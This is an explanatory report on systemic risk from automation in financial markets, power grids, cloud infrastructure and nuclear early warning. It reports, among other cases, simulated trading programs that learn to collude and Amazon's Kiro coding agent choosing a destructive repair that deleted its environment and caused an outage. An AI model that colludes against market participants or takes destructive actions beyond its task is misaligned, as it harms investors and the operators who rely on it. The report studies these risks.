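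The programs came to avoid heavy trading in two ways. When there was little random trading, the price showed whether someone had traded too heavily. The programs learned to respond by trading heavily themselves, which cut everyone's profits and discouraged cheating. When there was a lot of random trading, the price revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If a program traded heavily and lost money through bad luck, it gave that action a low score and rarely tried it again, so the score was never corrected. All the programs had this flaw, so they became too cautious together.

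Dou and colleagues call the second mechanism "artificial stupidity". It matters here because it requires almost no ability, and cleverer programs might be less prone to it. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Financial Times article, mentions a simulation from the Wharton School, where Dou and Goldstein work, as a reason regulators are concerned about manipulation.

The simulations provide little evidence about crashes, however. Collusion made prices less informative and the simulated market less liquid, which steadily harms other investors. A less liquid market is easier to destabilize, but the programs did not cause sudden collapses. They also learned over a huge number of rounds in a market with fixed rules and no new competitors, whereas real markets change much faster.

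Experiments with language models have been more reassuring. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Camerer and colleagues (2025) put language models into a classic laboratory market where everyone knows what the asset is worth. Human participants still tend to bid the price far above that value until it collapses. The models mostly kept the price close to that value and produced much smaller bubbles. But they also varied less than people in how they traded, and regulators fear this kind of uniformity.

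*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) describes an experiment on whether AI models herd when trading. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. A trader herds by ignoring the hint and copying the others. The models herded less than people do, relying more on their own hints. However, when explicitly told to maximise profit, they did herd in situations where copying was the best choice.

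Newer models have since overtaken those used in both experiments, and the test markets are so well known that the models' training data probably included descriptions of them. More importantly, Hansen and Lee measured whether models copy one another, but models can all sell at the same moment without copying if they interpret the same news in the same way. The experiment largely prevented this by giving each trader a separate hint.

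### The Bank of England's herding tests

The Bank of England's tests address this second kind of herding more directly. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the tests would focus on behaviour that could worsen sell-offs when markets are under stress. In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced the main project together with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank.

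BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers, dividing money among investments. The researchers will compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules, under controlled conditions. They want to learn how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. BIS has published this design but no results.

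The comparison with fixed rules is the most useful part of the design, because rule-based programs already sell together when prices fall and the important question for policy is whether language models would make this worse. But portfolio managers usually change their holdings over days or weeks, so even clear results from the project would be weak evidence about a crash that unfolds in seconds.

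*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech given on 30 June by the Bank of England's deputy governor, sets out measures that such simulations might lead to. One idea is to build public policy goals into a trading agent's objectives. Another is a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden also thinks it unrealistic for a person to approve every action an agent takes, which makes an automatic stop more important. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was also considering a stress test of AI's effects.

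### How much trading firms leave to AI

So far, according to Breeden, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026 supports this. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the shares of firms that used AI agents with different degrees of freedom:

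| What the firm lets its agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Take actions within set limits | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey covers all kinds of work in finance, not only trading. Fewer than one firm in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year, 凤凰网 reports, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they described their own practices. The percentages are also shares of firms rather than of money, so one very large trader among the 2% would matter more than dozens of small firms.

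*UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the same survey found firms still make limited use of AI for autonomous trading. The survey can't show whether agents at the few firms that allow autonomous trading could cause a major crash. Its figures for agents exclude the fixed trading programs that firms have relied on since before 2010.

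Firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers has grown faster than the autonomy of their AI systems. 凤凰网 reports that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, and that three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing arrangements. 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about security. One faulty update could therefore make several firms miscalculate their risks at once, even if people still approve every trade.

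The Bank of England has publicly become somewhat more worried about AI in financial markets. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in those markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). That month, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. But it worried that agents could move deposits and investments faster than banks and regulators can respond, even if each agent worked as intended (Business Quarter).

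### From a flash crash to a financial crisis

A price that falls and recovers within half an hour mostly moves money from people who sold at the bottom to people who bought. A crash does lasting harm only if it forces people to sell, interrupts payments, or frightens lenders into withdrawing their money.

Forced selling comes mainly from leverage, which means investing with borrowed money. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of bonds with $5 million of its own money and $95 million of borrowed money, so that it owns 20 times as much as it put in. If the bonds lose 3% of their value, they are worth $97 million, and only $2 million of the fund's own money is left. To get back to 20 times, the fund can hold only $40 million of bonds, so it has to sell $57 million worth, well over half of what it owns. These sales push the price down further and put other leveraged funds in the same position.

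If a crash is short enough that the price recovers before the lender asks for more security, the fund may not have to sell anything. Faster lending systems could remove this protection. A program that checks the value of the bonds every second could trigger a demand for money, or sell the bonds, during a dip that a daily check would have missed.

A slower crash hit Britain's government bond market in September 2022. Pension funds had invested in government bonds with borrowed money, and when bond prices fell, they had to sell more bonds to meet lenders' demands. The Bank of England bought about £19 billion of bonds to stop the cycle of falling prices and forced sales. No AI was involved, and the crash took days, which gave the Bank time to act.

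Similar conditions exist now. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. In a severe shock, their sales could disrupt those markets and pass losses on to the banks that lend to them. During the recent strains, though, trouble had spread little between markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) adds that when banks and other investors cut their risks at the same time, loans can become harder for households and companies to get. A fall in prices can lead to job losses in this way.

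Payments nearly failed after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow lost 22.6% in a day. Many large investors had followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which required selling futures as prices fell. Their sales pushed prices down further and triggered more selling, much as in 2010, but over hours. The next day, two large brokers waited hours for about $1.5 billion that a Chicago clearing house owed them. A clearing house collects from one side of a trade to pay the other, so doubts about it can make everyone hold on to their money. The Federal Reserve promised to supply cash and urged banks to keep lending. Payments went through, and no recession followed.

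The authorities could not prevent the 2008 financial crisis, which began with bad mortgage loans. Losses on those loans made lenders unsure which banks could repay them, and institutions that relied on day-to-day borrowing lost their funding within days. The US Government Accountability Office later reported estimates that the crisis had cost the United States as much as $10 trillion or more in lost output. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, put the worldwide loss at between $60 trillion and $200 trillion, depending on how much of the fall in output proved permanent.

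The 2008 financial crisis would therefore pass Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of $10 trillion in losses for a global catastrophe, though it killed far fewer people than their threshold of ten million deaths. *Economic suicides in the Great Recession in Europe and North America* (Reeves, McKee and Stuckler, 2014) estimated that the recession led to at least 10,000 additional suicides, assuming that earlier trends would otherwise have continued.

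No flash crash has ever caused a crisis as large as the one in 2008. Trading programs could start such a crisis or leave less time to contain it, but the losses in 2008 came from years of bad lending and too much short-term debt. The more investors borrow, the smaller the fall in prices needed to set off another crisis.

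## Automated control of power, networks and other infrastructure

People have to restart a power grid after a blackout, whereas share prices can recover within minutes without anyone's help. During the blackout, lifts, water pumps and home medical equipment stop working, and some people die.

Infrastructure has relied on automation for decades, and the best-documented automation failures came from programs that followed fixed rules. Operators are now adding machine-learning systems, so far mostly to give advice.

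### How infrastructure is controlled

Engineers call the computers that monitor and control physical equipment "operational technology". *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, groups this technology into levels and lists how AI is or could be used at each.

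| Level | What is there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Sensors, valves and switches | They supply data for training models |
| Local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Spotting anomalies, balancing loads |
| Local supervision | Control software and screens for one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble |
| Site-wide supervision | Software and records for a whole site | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
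| Business networks | Office computers | Language models and agents for analysis and paperwork |

In a power grid, supply has to match demand at every moment. Protective relays, which disconnect a line or generator when its current or voltage looks dangerous, act within fractions of a second. Control software adjusts the output of power stations over seconds and minutes. Operators handle whatever these systems don't, but they can't watch thousands of measurements at once, so they depend on software to alert them to problems.

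As a last resort, grid equipment also automatically cuts off some customers to keep power on for the rest. Engineers call this load shedding. North American grids run at 60 cycles a second, and this frequency drops when demand exceeds supply. In much of the north-east, load shedding starts at 59.3 cycles.

### The alarm that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the alarm program at the utility FirstEnergy stalled at about 2:14 pm. The program gave no sign that it had stopped, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was running normally.

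When the main server failed at 2:41, a backup server automatically took over its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but nobody checked with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. None was carrying more than its rated load. A neighbouring utility had phoned about a brief fault on one of them, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because it did not match the control room's screens.

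At 4:05:57 a fourth line disconnected under the extra load, and the cascade that followed lasted about seven minutes. Many relays disconnected healthy lines because an overload produces much the same readings as a short circuit. More than 508 generators at 265 power plants shut down.

People could not have stopped the cascade once it had begun, but the operators had almost two hours to act before that. The task force found that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed might have prevented the blackout. That is about 2% of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. The failed alarms left the operators without the information they needed to act.

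Some areas had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada's economic output was down 0.7% in August.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, blamed the disaster on decisions by people and organisations, not on the software. It argued in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". This is fair, since FirstEnergy should have trimmed its trees, and its alarms had failed before. But even good staff will miss trouble if an alarm program can fail unnoticed. A separate check that the program was still processing events could have warned the operators within minutes.

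### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. No attacker was involved, but the update disrupted far more computers than the WannaCry worm, which had infected about 230,000.

CrowdStrike explained the fault in a root cause analysis that August. Its software detects attacks using small data files, which the company updates often. One type of detection rule had 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had not used the last input, so the mismatch did no harm. The new file did use it, which made the program read memory it should not have. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. An automatic check should have rejected the file, but it had been written as if the program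 supplied all 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing every time they restarted, so they could not download the correction, and technicians had to delete the file by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take over 1,000 person-years. The true figure is lower because some machines recovered after repeated restarts.

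Customers could delay installing new versions of the program until others had tried them, but they could not delay the data files. Companies that waited to install new versions therefore still received the faulty file at the same time as everyone else.

The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could examine, though CrowdStrike disputed their method. There is no reliable estimate of deaths.

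### Data centres that left the grid together

A sudden drop in demand can also endanger a grid. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed in Virginia, in an area with many data centres. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, about 1,500 megawatts of demand then disappeared, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. The data centres' own equipment, not the utility, had switched them to backup power.

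After a fault, a utility's equipment usually disconnects the line and tries to reconnect it, since many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt made the voltage dip again. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for at most 0.07 seconds each time.

Data centres can run on batteries during a voltage dip and return to the grid afterwards. But some have controls that count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, keep the data centre on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

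Both automatic systems worked as intended. If the utility's equipment had waited another 45 seconds before its second round of attempts to reconnect the line, no three dips would have fallen within the same minute, and counters with the typical setting would not have reacted. Power Magazine points out that the counters did not account for how utilities normally reconnect lines. The data centres could act together without communicating because many had similar settings and all measured the same dips.

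The loss of demand pushed the voltage up to 7% above its normal level, and operators had to bring it down. NERC found that the voltage never became high enough to threaten reliability, so the headline of Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, which puts the number of data centres at 60, claims more than the evidence supports. The mechanism is still worrying, because European investigators found that in the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, rising voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further.

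The events are also getting larger. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that on 22 July 2026 another line fault in the same area caused about 3,800 megawatts of data centre load to switch to backup power. It was the largest such event that PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced. PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, and the rules allow 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early.

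### Automation in conflict with itself

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, and lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the programs that maintain internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend.

One program regularly writes a new plan that lists which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, working independently for the sake of reliability, install the plans. The failure took four steps:

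1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second copy installed a much newer plan and started to delete old ones.
3. The slow copy installed its plan over the newer one, relying on a check that was now out of date.
4. The second copy deleted that plan because it was old, which left the database without any address.

The automation could not repair the empty entry, so engineers had to do it. As with the backup parts Perrow criticised, the extra copies were meant to prevent failures but made this one possible.

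Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses after about two and a half hours. More than four-fifths of the outage came after they had fixed this original fault. The system that manages Amazon's servers had lost contact with many of them, and it started re-registering so many at once that attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue. Later, an automatic health check wrongly marked working equipment as faulty and removed it from service.

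Engineers ended the first problem by limiting new work and restarting machines, and the second by turning off the automatic removal of capacity. Amazon then disabled the address programs worldwide until it could fix them. It also decided to limit how much capacity an automatic health check can remove.

The outage disrupted banks, shops, messaging apps and government websites in several countries. CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. The total loss was probably larger, because many businesses have no insurance for short outages.

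| Failure | Mechanism | Size | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Silent alarm failure, then a cascade | 50 million people | Up to four days, longer in Ontario | $4 billion to $10 billion in the US |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The same fault on identical software | 8.5 million computers | Hours to more than a week | $5.4 billion for large US firms |
| Virginia data centres, 2024 | Separate protections with similar settings | 1,500 megawatts | Hours | No published estimate |
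| AWS, 2025 | Copies of a program interfering with each other | Many services in one region | About 14.5 hours | $38 million to $581 million insured |

All four were failures of ordinary automation, not of learned systems, although the data centres in Virginia may well have been running some learned systems. The failures are evidence of what can happen when automated systems are fast, uniform and closely connected, but they can't show whether learned systems would fail more or less often in the same roles.

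### Where learned systems are in use

Most machine-learning systems in infrastructure give advice or make forecasts. Grid operators have used them for years to predict demand and the output of wind and solar farms. The more recent examples below come mainly from the companies' own accounts.

| System | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at California's grid operator (2025) | Reads and sorts reports of equipment outages | Advises |
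| Wessex Water, England | Predicts blockages in sewers | Advises |
| Google's Green Light | Suggests new timings for traffic lights, which city engineers can accept or reject | Advises |
| Tesla's Autobidder | Chooses when large batteries buy and sell power | Controls |
| Cooling in Google's data centres, since 2018 | Adjusts cooling equipment every five minutes | Controls, within limits |
| A chemical plant in Japan, since 2022 | Adjusts valves on a distillation column | Controls |
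| Waymo's robotaxis | Drive passengers on public roads | Controls |

An AI system that starts by recommending actions can later be given direct control, as happened with the system Google uses to cool its data centers. In 2016 it only recommended settings to operators. Two years later Google let it apply the settings itself, partly because carrying out the recommendations took operators too much effort. A separate, conventional control system checks each instruction against safety limits, and operators can return to fixed rules at any time. A mistake by the AI could still overheat servers if those checks missed it.

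Cloud companies also use AI agents to maintain software. Amazon and Microsoft both offer agents that investigate outages and propose repairs. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an Amazon service had been down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions rather than the AI, and said the outage had affected a single cost-tracking service in part of China. Both explanations can be true, because the agent chose a destructive repair that the permissions allowed it to carry out.

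A failure in San Francisco is more informative because it involved many copies at once. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes send requests for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and stationary cars blocked streets until Waymo suspended the service.

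Human confirmation works well when one driverless car in a thousand requests it. If all 1,000 request it at once and 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, the last car waits 25 minutes. The same would be true of 1,000 water pumps or substations, so a company that relies on human approval needs either enough staff for the most requests it could get at once, or machines that can continue safely without an answer.

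No learned system is known to have caused a major blackout or water failure. This is mildly reassuring at best, because few such systems control anything important yet. Operators may also not know they have one. CISA notes that suppliers increasingly build AI into their equipment, and advises buyers to demand details of the AI and a way to switch it off.

### The December 2025 guidance

The nine agencies, from seven countries, say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They give the models' unreliability as the reason, including their tendency to invent plausible but false information. They also expect AI to make systems more complex and warn that closer links between automated actions could increase the risk of a cascade.

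CISA recommends that operators first ask whether an established technology would do the job just as well. If they use AI, they should test it away from live equipment, keep a list of everything that depends on it, and limit its active control unless a person is involved. The system should return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's results fall below a set standard. CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the control network for analysis without giving the AI lasting access to that network.

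They also worry that people who rely on AI may forget how to run equipment by hand, and that false alarms can distract them from real ones. Suppose a model checks 1,000 machines every day, catches 99% of those about to fail and raises a false alarm for 1% of the rest. If there is one failure in the whole group every ten days, the model produces about 100 false alarms for each real one. Staff would soon learn to ignore its alarms, even though it is 99% accurate.

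The advice to involve people is sensible but incomplete. A person can't approve each action of a relay that has to act within a fraction of a second, and CISA acknowledges that problems with active AI control can grow before operators notice them. The 2003 blackout showed that operators also need information that doesn't come from the system they are supervising. The guidance addresses this need by recommending that staff check an AI's output against other sensors, or by sight and sound.

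The guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU's rules for AI in critical infrastructure. It gives no figures on how common such systems are or how often they fail, and its one worked example, a model that predicts generator failures, is fictional. The guidance therefore shows what the agencies are worried about but offers little evidence of how large the danger is.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's network fault grounded flights across the United States for hours. Many people suspected a common cause, and some suspected AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were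 linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

The connection to AI is indirect. AI tools are finding software flaws faster, so organisations are rushing to install updates before attackers can use those flaws, and a hurried update can break something else. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) also describes AI finding flaws faster. Officials have supported this explanation for only one of the outages, and it is speculative for the others.

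In *Outages keep piling up*, the security journalist Whittaker (2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that organisations have neglected old software for decades, and adds that large outages almost never turn out to be attacks. Neglect may well make hurried patching riskier, since an update is more likely to break a system that nobody fully understands any more.

Chance could also explain part of the cluster. If large outages happened independently, at an average of two a week, about one week in 19 would still have five or more, which is two or three weeks a year. A single bad week is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. If hurried patching is making systems less reliable, the number of outages should stay high for months, and should be highest where organisations install the most updates.

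### Deaths during blackouts

Official counts of deaths during a blackout usually include only the obvious cases, such as people poisoned by fumes from a generator. Researchers estimate the deaths these counts miss by comparing total deaths with the number expected without the blackout.

Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. Deaths from accidents rose by 122%, though this figure is very uncertain (range 28% to 287%), and deaths from disease rose by 25%. A review, *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, lists possible reasons, including the strain of climbing stairs when lifts had stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

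The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 lasted about ten hours, and officials reported eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had 167 extra deaths (range 28 to 300) on the day of the blackout and the two days after it. More than half of these deaths were among women aged 85 and over. The study found no clear increase in Portugal.

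A separate Spanish analysis, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both studies use the same death counts and differ only in their estimates of expected deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou detected no increase over the whole week. This may be because some of those who died were so frail that the blackout shortened their lives by only a few days, but a small effect is also harder to detect over a longer period.

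The blackouts caused about 11 deaths per million people in New York and three or four per million in Spain. New York's blackout lasted longer and came in hot weather, while Spain's came in mild weather. Heat may also have contributed to deaths in Florida after Hurricane Irma in 2017. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that nursing home residents there had about 25% higher odds of dying within a week if their home had lost power.

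By these measures, a blackout of a day or two that affects tens of millions of people kills perhaps a few hundred. That exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries but is far below the 10,000 deaths at which Bostrom and Cirkovic's undecided zone begins.

### What keeps failures local

A grid can limit a cascade by splitting into islands, which are parts that run separately. In 2003 most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces separated from the failing grid and kept their power. Large hydroelectric plants helped an island in western New York do the same.

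An island survives only if its supply roughly matches its demand. Load shedding in North America is designed to cut at least 25% to 30% of demand. An island with 10,000 megawatts of demand and 8,000 of supply can therefore shed 20% and stabilise, but one with only 6,000 megawatts of supply would have to shed 40% and would probably collapse. The task force found that some generators shut down in 2003 before load shedding could restore the balance, because their owners had not coordinated the settings.

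Similar coordination would help with data centres. Grid operators could require them to stay connected through short voltage dips. Utilities could also take the data centres' counters into account when timing reconnection attempts, as NERC recommends. NERC also asks whether large customers should have to meet its reliability standards.

Staged updates limit how far a software failure spreads, much as dividing a grid into islands limits a blackout. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company introduced staged releases for these files afterwards. Delaying an update leaves computers exposed to the flaws it fixes, and attackers can now produce a working exploit within an hour of its release. A delay of a few hours is usually still worthwhile, since most users take weeks to install updates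 anyway.

The ability to run a system by hand protects against failures of its automation, but it is easily lost. Hospital staff hit by WannaCry could go back to pen and paper because they still knew how. A water company that has run its pumps automatically for 20 years may have nobody left who can run them by hand, or too few people to visit every site. Regular practice without the automation is the only good way to find out whether staff could cope, and it costs money even when nothing is wrong.

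### What a long regional outage would do

Protective relays helped spread the 2003 blackout, but they also disconnected generators and lines before these could suffer serious damage, so most of the equipment was ready to restart and the blackout ended within days. A failure that destroyed large transformers would be much worse, since manufacturers can take years to deliver replacements.

The effects would also change as a blackout continued. Many mobile phone masts have batteries for only a few hours, and hospitals usually have generator fuel for a few days. After that they need deliveries, but filling stations need electricity to pump fuel. Water pressure drops as pumps stop. Sewage treatment fails, refrigerated food spoils in shops, and customers can't pay electronically. The death rates from New York and Spain are a poor guide to this stage because both blackouts ended before it began.

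Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in September 2017 is a better guide to the death toll of a long outage. Some areas had no power for most of a year. A George Washington University study commissioned by the island's government estimated 2,975 extra deaths by February 2018 in a population of about 3.3 million. At the same rate, an outage affecting 50 million people would kill about 45,000. This estimate is rough because the hurricane also destroyed homes and roads, so the power failure caused only some of the deaths. A long outage could also be deadlier in a colder climate or a denser city.

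The insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated in 2015 that an outage affecting 93 million people in the north-eastern United States, with some areas dark for weeks, would cost $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. This estimate and the one based on Puerto Rico would put a long regional outage in the undecided zone, well short of a global catastrophe. Both assume that fuel, engineers and spare parts can still arrive from elsewhere. If several large regions failed at once, much of that help would not come, and deaths could rise far faster than the number of people without power.

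## Automation in nuclear warning and military targeting

A false warning of nuclear attack could lead a leader to fire back, which could kill far more people than the tens of thousands who might die in a widespread power failure lasting weeks. Nine states hold roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the United States and Russia keep many of theirs ready to launch within minutes. Because these weapons already exist, the possible harm does not depend on how capable the warning system is. For example, a faulty computer chip that cost less than 50 cents caused two US false alarms in June 1980.

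In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke compared the risk from AI in nuclear weapons systems with that from autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input. They defined a global catastrophe as one million deaths across several regions, a tenth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure. Even by this lower threshold, they thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a catastrophe soon, because of their cost and the limited numbers that states could produce. Ukraine has since built millions of cheap drones a year, which weakens the point about production, although people still steer most of them. Maas and colleagues saw much more potential for catastrophe in combining AI with nuclear weapons.

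### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if a submarine launches it nearby. After staff have assessed a warning, a leader might have only a few minutes to decide.

| Date | What the screens showed | What people did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A full-scale Soviet attack | Launched the president's airborne command post, without the president | About six minutes until satellite data failed to confirm an attack |
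| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, later 2,020 | Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific | 32 minutes |
| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 missiles | Bomber crews started their engines again | 17 minutes until the bomber command ended its alert |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles, one after another | A Soviet officer reported a false alarm | A few minutes to decide what to report |

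The false missile attack of 1979 looked realistic because it came from an exercise. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a technician had put a training tape into a working computer at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, from the same group, reports that investigators could never reproduce the failure that sent the exercise to the main warning centres. According to a memo to President Carter, held by the National Security Archive, the system automatically passed such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Officers in several places saw the same attack, but this was not independent confirmation because the data came from one computer. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter of the "tremendous danger" (UPI, 2019).

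The 1980 alarms came from messages that NORAD sent constantly so that engineers could check that the circuits worked. The messages gave the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, but a failing chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

At 2:25 am on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2 missiles and then 200. About two minutes later, the duty officer ordered crews to start their engines. Within another minute, NORAD announced that no sensor had detected anything, but false numbers kept appearing. At 2:49, an officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference, even though every command post had reportedly concluded by then that the data were wrong. This triggered more precautions, including the take-off in the Pacific.

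Sources disagree about which alarm led an aide to wake Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with news of an attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979, but the Union of Concerned Scientists dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour of the call.

In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported missile launches after detecting sunlight reflected from clouds. Before radar could have confirmed or ruled out an attack, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that he did not trust the new satellite system.

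### Human judgement or independent checks

Popular accounts usually credit human judgement with preventing war. Gizmodo writes that Petrov's decision, based on a "funny feeling", saved humanity from nuclear destruction. Others argue that no government would have fired until several separate sources had confirmed an attack. Time reported that after the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that ambiguous computer data would never lead to an irreversible step. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said much the same about Petrov's case, though both governments had an obvious reason to sound reassuring.

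The American alarms mostly support the second view. Satellites and radars showed no missiles, and officers could look at those data directly. The officers' judgement was not especially good, since in June 1980 they took half an hour to end the alert even though they had the correct sensor readings.

Petrov's case is better evidence for the value of human judgement, because he had no second source to check the warning against when he made his report. But he controlled no weapons, and if he had passed the warning on, his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation. They might not have waited, since relations with the United States were very bad and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

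A second sensor system is valuable only if it fails independently of the first. Suppose satellites and radars each produce three convincing false alarms a year, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. If the alarms are independent, a satellite alarm and a radar alarm overlap about once every 2,900 years. If 1% of each system's alarms have a cause that affects both systems, both give a false alarm together about once every 33 years.

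AI could introduce a shared source of error into nuclear warning. A program that combines satellite and radar data into one assessment would save time, but if officers saw only that assessment, a single error could mislead them about both sources. Keeping the original readings on separate screens would still let officers compare the two sources, provided they had time.

The world's survival is only weak evidence that these four alarms posed little danger. If each had carried a 15% chance of war, there would still have been a 52% chance of no war. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that such errors could eventually happen under the wrong conditions. None of the four happened during fighting between the superpowers, when officers would have expected an attack and might have taken an ambiguous radar reading as proof of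 one.

### Flash war

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, popularised the idea of a "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018). In such a war, automated forces on two sides would react to each other and escalate a clash before leaders understood what was happening, much as trading programs reacting to each other deepened the stock market crash of May 2010.

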